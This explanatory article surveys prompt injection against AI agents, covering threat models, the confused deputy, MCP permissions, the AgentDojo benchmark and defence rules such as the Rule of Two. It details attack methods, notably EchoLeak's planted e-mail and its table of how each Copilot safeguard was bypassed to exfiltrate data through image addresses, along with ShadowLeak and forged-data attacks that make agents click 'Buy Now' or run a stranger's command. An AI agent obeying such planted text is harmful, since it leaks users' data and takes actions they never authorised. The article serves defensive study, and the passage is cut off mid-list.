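# Prompt injection and poisoned tools as routes to unintended agent access: threat models and containment

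## How an AI agent comes to act on text written by strangers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on what they return. A tool call is a structured request by the model, for example to read a file or send an e-mail, and ordinary software outside the model executes it. Agents sort mail, write code, book travel and search the web, and in most of that work they read text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, some of which may contain instructions. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that changes what a model does. A chatbot that follows such text usually gives a bad answer, but an agent can delete a record or leak a mailbox, which is why Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call prompt injection "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

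The harm here is unintended access, meaning any read, action or permission beyond what the user's task called for. An attacker can gain it by planting text in a web page or an e-mail, or by using a poisoned tool, whose description, returned results or later updates carry text or data meant to mislead the agent. Model-level defences depend on a model reading text correctly, whether through careful prompt wording, extra training or a detector. Containment uses software outside the model to enforce limits on the agent's actions, whatever the model decides.

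### One turn of the loop

For example, an AI office assistant might have four tools, for reading mail, searching files, adding calendar events and sending mail. Its user asks it to find a supplier's invoice and put the due date in the calendar. The invoice came in an e-mail written by someone outside the company. To do the task, the assistant needs to look through the mail, and it may need to search the files, before adding one calendar event, but it doesn't need to send anything.

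Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the agent loop as six steps, two of them optional (fetching background documents from a database, and reasoning about a plan before acting). Without the optional ones, the invoice job goes roughly like this:

1. The software running the agent puts together the model's input. This contains the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, a description of each of the four tools, and the user's request.
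2. The model generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its parameters. Here it is a mail search for the supplier's name.
3. The software runs that search on the mail server and gets the invoice e-mail back.
4. The software appends the e-mail to the input.
5. The model runs again on the longer input and generates the next call, a calendar event on the date it found in the e-mail. The loop goes on until the model writes a reply to the user in place of another call.

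By step 5 the model is working from text by at least four parties: the developer, whoever wrote the tool descriptions, the user and the supplier. It all arrives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes in and puts out. A conventional program would have a separate input for each kind of data, but an agent, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps everything in a single context memory, with separators between the different kinds of input. The separators are also tokens, and models do not reliably follow them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that when a passage's style conflicts with its separators, the style outweighs the separators.

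If the supplier's e-mail contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the assistant receives that sentence in the same input as the user's request, and either one may lead to the next tool call. The assistant can't ignore the e-mail, because it contains the due date. In most useful agent work, the user similarly asks for something that depends on a document they haven't read, and the agent has to let the document's contents influence what it does next. The difficulty is letting the supplier determine the date without also letting them determine which tool runs.

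### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than most AI agents. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a passage from English to French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that the trick mattered because developers were building products by joining their own prompts to other people's text and sending the result to the model as one string.

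Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, a visitor can type a fragment of query language and get the database to execute it. The fix is to send the query and the username separately, so that the database never parses the username as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions in one slot and data in another. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

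In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. This is direct injection, in which the text arrives in the user's own turn. An early public case came within days, when a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Strangers used instructions in their posts to make the bot reveal its original instructions and threaten the president. This embarrassed the start-up, but the bot could do little worse because it could only write posts.

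Indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no direct access to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products. They found, for instance, that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside the chat, even if the user couldn't see the text. They distinguished between leaving text on a public page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve and e-mailing it directly to the target. They also described an attack on a personal assistant that can read and send mail and access personal data. This was a prediction in early 2023, but it now describes the office assistant with the invoice fairly well.

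One of their routes falls between direct and indirect injection. A person copies a snippet containing hidden instructions from a website and pastes it into the chat, so text written by an outsider arrives in the user's turn. This matters because most security designs treat the user's turn as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues do too, but they note that the assumption can be wrong. Research has moved towards indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 were on direct injection and 20 on indirect, with the indirect work concentrated on agents.

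Prompt injection is also easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues used the term broadly enough to cover users who get round a model's content restrictions, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His distinction, as reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* on the personal site maxime.sh, is that jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted and untrusted text and cannot occur unless the two are joined.

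In practice, prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in who is harmed and what the attacker asks for. Someone who jailbreaks a model is usually its user and wants output that the developer trained it to refuse. In the invoice case, the user is the victim, and the attacker only needs the model to forward a document by e-mail, which an office assistant would normally do. The request is wrong because of where it came from, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little about this problem.

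### Credentials, scopes and MCP

Sending an e-mail gives the supplier no right to read the company's mail. The software that runs the agent has that right and exercises it through a credential, which is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts as proof that a program may act for someone. Web services usually use OAuth, a standard set out in Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), which lets an application obtain limited access to a service on behalf of the person who owns the data. The user approves the office assistant once, and the mail provider issues an access token. The token need not appear in the model's input, but the assistant's software attaches it to every mail call the model generates, including one prompted by an outsider's text. The mail provider then receives a valid request from an application its customer approved.

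What the token permits depends on its scopes. A scope is the set of actions and data that a credential, or a task, is meant to cover. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. The integration company Nango lists separate Gmail scopes for viewing messages and settings, for sending, and for reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail. Google's *Restricted Scopes* page also lists a read-only scope for Drive, its file storage service. A developer who wanted an assistant only for calendar entries could leave out the sending scope, and then no text in an invoice could cause that token to send mail. But the Gmail scope for viewing messages covers the mailbox, while the task needs only one e-mail from one supplier. No listed scope is limited to a single invoice, so the credential covers more than the task requires, and an attacker can exploit the excess access.

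The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which agents discover and call tools that separate servers offer. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, the client, which is the software on the agent's side, asks a server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the parameters. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, the server executes it, and the client passes the result back to the model. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require it. Whoever runs the server also writes the tool descriptions, so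 a hostile operator can put instructions to the model in them.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), permissions are sent separately from all this text. For servers reached over the web, MCP's authorization rules have the client put an access token in the header of every request, and the server must check that the token is valid and was meant for that server. If the token's scopes are insufficient, the server should return an error listing the missing ones. A client acting for a user should then try to obtain a broader token, with the authorization server consulting the user where necessary. An agent's permissions can therefore expand during a task, and an injected instruction may trigger the request for broader access. These checks establish whether a client may make a call, but not whether the call is relevant to the user's request. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and programs on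 the user's own machine should get credentials from their local environment instead.

### How researchers measure attacks

The basic measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate can mislead on its own, because an assistant that never opened an email would score zero but would also fail at useful tasks such as finding an invoice. Researchers therefore also report task completion, usually called "utility".

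Many of the published numbers come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates four workplaces, each with working tools and made-up data. Each pairing of a user task with an attacker goal in the same workplace makes one security case.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
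| Slack (team messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In the Workspace suite, which is close to the invoice example, a user might ask the agent to count the day's appointments, and one attacker goal is to make the agent send a security code from the user's mail to an outside address. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and the agent will come across it during the task, such as in the body of an e-mail. After the agent has worked through the task with its tools, fixed code inspects the simulated workplace to see whether the appointment exists, the e-mail went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection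 that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Suppose the office assistant enters the right due date and also forwards a contract to a stranger. The user sees a correct calendar and has no reason to suspect anything. AgentDojo counts that run as a success for the attacker, and excludes it from utility under attack because of the side effect.

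A low attack success rate can also mean that the model isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that this was because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. Those models are long out of date, but the AgentDojo benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports runs of 13 models from six providers on all four suites. The set of cases also differs between papers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives over 900 pairings where the original paper had 629, so AgentDojo percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

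The choice of attack affects the score at least as much. The main comparison in 2024 used the same generic message for every model. Debenedetti and colleagues also allowed a stricter count, in which a security case is lost if any attack from a collection succeeds, to approximate an attacker who picks the best attack for each situation. They intended others to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises with knowledge of the defence. An agent's result against the generic message is weak evidence of how it would fare against adaptive attacks.

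## Threat models: who attacks, what they control and what counts as a breach

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what a system has to protect, who might attack it and what those attackers can do. A claim that an agent is secure makes sense only relative to such a model. If a company tests its office assistant only against outsiders who send it e-mail, a good result is no evidence that it can resist a hostile colleague or a dishonest tool provider.

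### The usual assumptions

Narisetty and colleagues set out what they describe as the field's standard threat model. The assets are the integrity of consequential actions, such as sending mail or moving money, and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach. In the invoice example, the company's mail and files should stay private, and the office assistant should send mail and change the calendar only as the user intended.

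Trust depends on the channel that text comes through. The developer's system prompt and whatever the user types are trusted. Web pages, files, e-mails, tool results, stored memory and the outputs of other agents are untrusted. A supplier's e-mail is untrusted even if the supplier is honest, because anyone can send an e-mail.

The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep rewriting the planted text to get past them. But the attacker can't change the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces limits on the agent. *Conflux*, a proposed access-control design for agents (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), also puts the company's list of permissions and its records of who wrote what out of the attacker's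 reach. Containment depends on these exclusions, since an attacker who could edit the permissions wouldn't need to mislead the agent.

Other threat models include more attackers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists a careless or malicious user, a compromised sub-agent (a helper agent that does part of the job), a tool provider who misdescribes a tool, someone intercepting network traffic, and an insider who gives the agent overly broad credentials. It excludes tampering with training or hardware, unless that directly affects what the agent is allowed to do at runtime. It treats the model as unreliable rather than malicious, so something else has to authorise the tool calls the model requests.

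### The confused deputy

In the invoice attack, the assistant uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who shouldn't benefit from them, so nobody has to steal a password. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

The incident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, was in a directory called SYSX. It recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler for the debugging output. The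 operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

It's hard to blame any one line of code. Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but people had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some had legitimate access to SYSX. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. He concluded that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence to write in SYSX, and no way to indicate which it was using. If it had tried to write the debugging file on the user's authority alone, the operating system would have refused.

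Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

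In the invoice example, the assistant is the deputy. Its user gives it access to the company's mail, and the supplier's text influences how it uses that access. The mail server checks whether the assistant may send mail, much as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler, and allows the request. The same request would fail if the assistant made it on the supplier's authority, because the supplier has no right to send the company's documents anywhere.

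The analogy isn't exact. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that its authority is spread across several people and programs, and that the hostile request arrives inside content such as an e-mail. Hardy's user, by contrast, ran the compiler and filled in a field meant for a file name. These differences make the agent harder to repair. A programmer could, with effort, find every place where the compiler writes a file and specify the right authority for each. An agent's tool call may depend on anything in the model's input, so there is no equivalent line of code to correct.

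### The chain of principals

To work out whose authority an agent is using, it helps to list everyone who has some. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can grant, limit and record. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in an agent system in five layers, which fit the invoice job as follows:

| Layer | Principal | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The employee who wants the due date |
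| 1 | Operator or deployer | The company, which chose the tools and supplied the credentials |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | The assistant, which plans the job and chooses tool calls |
| 3 | Sub-agents | A finance agent, if the assistant passes on part of the job |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The mail server and the calendar |

Authority starts with the user, within limits the company sets, and should narrow at each step. An employee who asks for a due date hasn't authorised a payment, so neither the assistant nor a finance agent working for it should be able to make one for this task.

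The supplier doesn't appear in the table because it has no authority to pass on. Its text enters through the mail server, which the agent needs permission to use but which also delivers text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues therefore map who gave authority to whom separately from where each piece of information came from. A decision about a tool call needs both maps, because the agent may be using a valid credential to carry out a stranger's request.

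They illustrate this with a case close to the invoice job. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment or for data to be forwarded. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls a tool with a valid credential, and the tool carries out the request. The service at the end can verify which program is calling, but it has no information about the message that prompted the call. (A series of individually permitted calls can do similar damage without any one of them looking wrong.)

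### When does an action escalate privilege?

Conflux turns this idea into a precise test. Let *I(e, a)* be the set of principals who influenced action *a* during a run *e* of the agent. Let *P<sub>t</sub>(u, a)* mean that principal *u* has permission for action *a* at time *t*, when the action takes place. Then the action escalates privilege if and only if:

*there is some u in I(e, a) for which P<sub>t</sub>(u, a) is false.*

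An agent's action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacks permission to take it. A person influences an action by supplying data for it or by affecting which action the agent takes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of Ava, who asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report by her colleague Ben. The update escalates privilege unless both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. This holds whether Ben's report contains a hidden instruction or an ordinary fact.

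The table below applies the definition to the invoice job. It assumes that the developer and the authors of the tool descriptions, who also influence every call, have all the permissions they need.

| Action | Who influenced it | Who lacks permission | Escalates privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mail for the supplier's name | User | Nobody | No |
| Forward a contract to a stranger, as the invoice e-mail asks | User, supplier | Supplier | Yes |
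| Add the invoice's due date to the calendar | User, supplier | Supplier | Yes |
| Forward a contract to a stranger, as a colleague's planted note asks | User, colleague | Nobody | No |

The second row describes the attack that the definition should cover, and it does if the company keeps a record of who may send mail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat messages as disclosures and govern them by separate rules on visibility and consent. Their main security result doesn't cover messages.

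The third row is more awkward, because the user asked the assistant to add the due date. The supplier has no permission to write to the company's calendar, but the supplier's date determines what the assistant writes there. Conflux includes an almost identical case, in which an agent that has read an outside document tries to create an event. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt present it as an attack, and their rule, which requires permission from everyone who influenced an action, blocks it. The rule would also stop the assistant from adding the due date from an honest supplier's invoice. They claim only that the rule is safe, and they accept that it can refuse legitimate tasks.

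The company could give suppliers permission to create calendar events, but permission under this definition covers a kind of action whatever its details, so a supplier who could influence one event could influence any event. Narisetty and colleagues describe tasks like this, where untrusted text has to drive a consequential action, as the deepest open problem for defences that enforce limits outside the model. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

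In the last row, the attacker is a colleague who is allowed to send company documents by e-mail. They leave a note in a shared file, and the assistant forwards a contract from the user's files. The user never wanted the contract sent, but everyone who influenced the action has permission for it, so no privilege escalation takes place. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that an adversary can use authority they already hold, and that their definition doesn't cover this. It also doesn't cover collusion between two people who each have permission. And because permission doesn't depend on an action's details, someone who is allowed to make payments can influence the amount or the recipient without escalating privilege.

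So privilege escalation and unintended access can occur separately. The user wanted the calendar entry even though it escalates privilege, and the colleague's attack involves unintended access without any escalation. A system that prevented every escalation would stop outsiders from using authority that isn't theirs, but it would also need some way to check whether an action fits the user's task.

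### Three practical tests

The formal definition requires a record of everyone who influenced each action. Three simpler approaches only require developers to list what an agent can read and what it can do.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who plants the right text can get an agent with all three to read private data and send it to them. The invoice assistant has all three because it can read the company's mail, is exposed to untrusted e-mail from the supplier and can send mail.

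The developer could remove the sending tool, which the invoice job doesn't need, but would also have to close other routes for external communication. Willison counts any web request as one, including a request that loads an image, and even a link for the user to click. He adds that people who combine MCP tools from different sources can create the trifecta without noticing, because each tool may contribute a different part of it.

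If the developer closes every route out, the assistant passes Willison's test, but text in the invoice could still make it fill the calendar with false appointments. In a later post, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and recommended a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is partly based on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

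- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or adding a calendar event. If a task needs all three properties, a human should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should use another reliable check. The invoice job needs all three even without the sending tool, because it uses the supplier's e-mail, the private mailbox and a change to the calendar. Under Meta's rule, the user should approve the event before the assistant adds it. That seems reasonable for one calendar event, which the user can compare with the invoice in a few seconds.

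Meta also uses an e-mail agent to show how to avoid combining all three properties. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't handle an invoice from a new supplier. It could work without private data, for instance in a test environment, but then it couldn't use the mailbox that holds the invoice. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a human has checked the draft. The last of these suits the invoice job best. Meta allows some agents to change configuration partway through, for example by browsing the web first and switching off communication before opening internal systems. This doesn't help much here, because the untrusted e-mail and the private data are in the same mailbox.

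Willison called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available, but he soon added to the same post that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe. For example, an assistant that reads the invoice and can write to the calendar but can't see private data satisfies the rule, assuming that the calendar doesn't count as a sensitive system. The supplier could still get it to add false appointments. Willison thought that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta warns that users may approve actions blindly and that its rule doesn't replace least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

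OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more specific approach called source-and-sink analysis. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice job, the supplier's e-mail is a source and the sending tool is a sink. The calendar tool is also a sink if false appointments would do harm or if it can send invitations to outsiders.

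This approach lets the developer add a check at one sink without changing the rest of the agent. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT with Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. A similar check on the invoice assistant would stop it from forwarding the contract but allow it to put the due date in the user's own calendar. It would also let through a false due date, because nothing leaves the company. The developer has to decide which sinks are dangerous, and the analysis misses any that are left off the list.

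OpenAI justifies this approach by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble this kind of deception. It cites an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI also claims that most of the attacks it knows about fail because its safety training leads the agent to refuse, but it gives no figures.

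### Where threat models disagree

The biggest disagreement is probably about the user, whose input the standard threat model trusts. Surapani and colleagues include users among the possible attackers. In Conflux, the user is one of several principals and has limited permissions. Neither view settles what should happen when an employee copies the supplier's e-mail into the chat. If the software records the employee instead of the supplier as the author, nothing that follows counts as escalation under the formal definition. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt rule this out by assuming that copied text keeps its original authors. A company that wants to rely on the definition has to ensure that this assumption holds, even for text that people copy by hand.

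Tool servers raise a similar problem. The standard threat model lists tool results as untrusted, but a developer may treat a tool's description as part of the agent's configuration and trust it like the system prompt. Surapani and colleagues count providers who lie in tool names, descriptions or parameter schemas as attackers. Conflux attributes the text a tool returns to its recorded author, which works if the server passes everything on faithfully. But a hostile server could deliver a genuine message from one person and suppress a conflicting message from another. The record would then show only the honest author, although the server had influenced the agent's decision. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

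Memory matters most for the Rule of Two because Meta counts the three properties within a single session. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's e-mail on Monday and saves a note about it, then loads that note on Tuesday in a new session with access to private files. The note could contain the supplier's instructions, even though Tuesday's session may seem free of untrusted input. Narisetty and colleagues avoid this by treating stored memory as untrusted. A developer using Meta's rule would have to do the same or record where each note came from.

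They treat the outputs of other agents as untrusted too, and Surapani and colleagues consider what a compromised sub-agent could do. The formal result in Conflux counts each agent as a principal, but it doesn't cover agents that delegate work to one another or collude. If the invoice assistant passes the job to a finance agent, the result doesn't guarantee that the finance agent's authority stays within what the employee delegated.

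Finally, threat models differ on whether the attacker adapts. The standard threat model assumes an adaptive attacker, but many evaluations use only a fixed set of attacks. If the invoice assistant asks its user to approve every outgoing e-mail, an adaptive attacker may write a request that the user is likely to approve instead of trying to avoid the approval step. Conflux accounts for adaptation by assuming that the model might propose any action. A cleverer injection then can't make the model do anything worse than Conflux already assumes, but the attacker could still try to get false information into the record of who influenced the action.

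## Instructions and false data hidden in content the agent reads

A supplier's e-mail can make the office assistant forward a contract only if the assistant finds the e-mail, the model receives the planted sentence and acts on it, and the assistant has a tool and a permission that fit the request. A defence can work at any of these points. In EchoLeak, probably the best-documented case in a commercial product, Microsoft had safeguards at several of them, and researchers got past each one. Two attacks that researchers published in 2026 need no competing instruction. The attacker gives the agent false information, and the agent carries on with the user's task.

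### From planted text to tool call

Placing the text is usually easy. Anyone can e-mail the office assistant, and anyone with an account can review a product or comment on a public software project. The attacker may want to hide the text if people will also see the page or message. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint, found instructions in page metadata, in near-transparent text one pixel high and in source code comments, which browsers don't display. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that remove invisible content before the model reads the page, so an attacker would have to leave the text in plain view, for instance in a product review.

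Next, the agent has to retrieve the text. On the web, the attacker can wait for a user to send an agent to the page, or try to push the page up the search results. A mail assistant usually looks for messages related to the user's question, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask. An e-mail about holiday allowances is no use if the victim only asks about invoices. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may even work without direct input from the user. That could happen with an agent that sorts incoming mail automatically.

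The text then has to enter the model's input intact. Some products run a classifier over incoming content and try to block anything that resembles an injection. Retrieval software may split a long document and pass on only the parts that match the question, so the planted text has to be in one of those parts.

Whether the text changes the agent's plan depends on the model. Blunt orders to abandon the user's task now rarely work against at least some recent models. Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction attacks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark, against an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defences. Only 0.2% succeeded, though the set of attacks was fixed.

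To carry out a changed plan, the agent still needs a suitable tool, a credential that permits the action and, in some products, the user's approval. Sewani considers a browsing agent low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send e-mail, run commands or make payments.

An attacker who wants a payment made or a file deleted needs nothing more. One who wants data also needs a way to get it out, which many chat interfaces provide by displaying links and images, even if the agent has no tool for sending messages. A web address can contain other text, such as a password from the user's files. When the user clicks the link, or the browser loads the image, the request delivers that text to whoever runs the server. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing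 e-mail made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters, though the user had to click the link for the data to be sent.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that did not require the user to click anything. Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office software, and only an organisation's own staff can use it. To answer a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and gives the model whatever seems relevant. The mailbox also contains messages from outsiders. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

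The attack arrived as an ordinary e-mail with no attachment. It covered several common workplace topics to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it for an unrelated question. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, the model received the e-mail together with the company's own documents. The e-mail contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the model's input and put it into the address of an image. Copilot included the image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the secret, to the researchers' server.

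Microsoft had safeguards against nearly every part of this:

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | The e-mail read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
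| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References in the answer | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The e-mail asked the reader not to refer to it |

The third safeguard was the hardest to bypass. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The Teams route did not require the victim to accept anything. Calling it "zero-click" is still a slight overstatement, because somebody had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail.

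The attacker could get anything in the model's input at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker couldn't get the whole mailbox or choose which question the employee asked. But Copilot tends to fetch the documents most relevant to the question, and the e-mail left the model to choose the most damaging item.

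None of the safeguards in the table separated outside mail from internal documents once both were in the model's input. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Leaving out a sending tool would have helped with the invoice assistant but not here, because Copilot already couldn't send e-mail and the browser made the outgoing request while displaying the answer.

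*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability record, published on 11 June 2025, doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the link and image formats used in the attack from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Removing those formats blocks the route by which data could leave, but only the restrictions on external messages address the mixing of outside and internal text.

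The record reproduced by GCVE (2025) gives the flaw two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that requires no account or user action and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected.

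EchoLeak was demonstrated on a live product, not used to steal data. Reddy and Gujral present it as the first case of prompt injection causing concrete data loss in a production system. Willison (2025) saw it as less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products and another case of his "lethal trifecta".

Data can also leak without passing through the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail led the agent to find sensitive mail and visit a web address containing data from it. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might not have recorded it. A list of approved image sources in the browser would not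 have stopped the attack. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

### Forging the facts an agent relies on

In agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker gives the agent a false fact in a form that the model mistakes for a record produced by its own tools. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack doesn't need the model to follow an instruction.

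A mail tool returns each message as separate fields for the sender, subject and body, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. A conventional program reads the punctuation by strict rules, so nothing in the body can change the sender field. A language model reads the punctuation less strictly and may treat one e-mail as two, the second apparently from someone else, if the body contains text that looks like the start of another message. In the invoice job, a stranger could use this to make it look as if the finance director had written to approve a payment.

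Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in two lines. Let *I* be the instructions in the model's input, *D<sub>T</sub>* the trusted data, such as a sender's address, *D<sub>U</sub>* the untrusted data, such as the body of an e-mail, and *A* the text the attacker adds to it. When an ordinary injection succeeds, the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

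*LLM(I, D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)*

When agent data injection succeeds, the output is almost the same as if that text were part of the trusted data:

*LLM(I, D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> + A) ≈ LLM(I, D<sub>T</sub> + A, D<sub>U</sub>)*

Training a model to ignore orders in the content it reads deals with hidden instructions but not with false data, because false data leaves the user's and developer's instructions unchanged.

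They demonstrated three attacks on real products:

- **False buttons.** Web agents often refer to the buttons on a page by number. A planted product review described a "Read More" button and gave it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews clicked it to read further and placed an order. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- **False authors.** A developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment, by the maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine.
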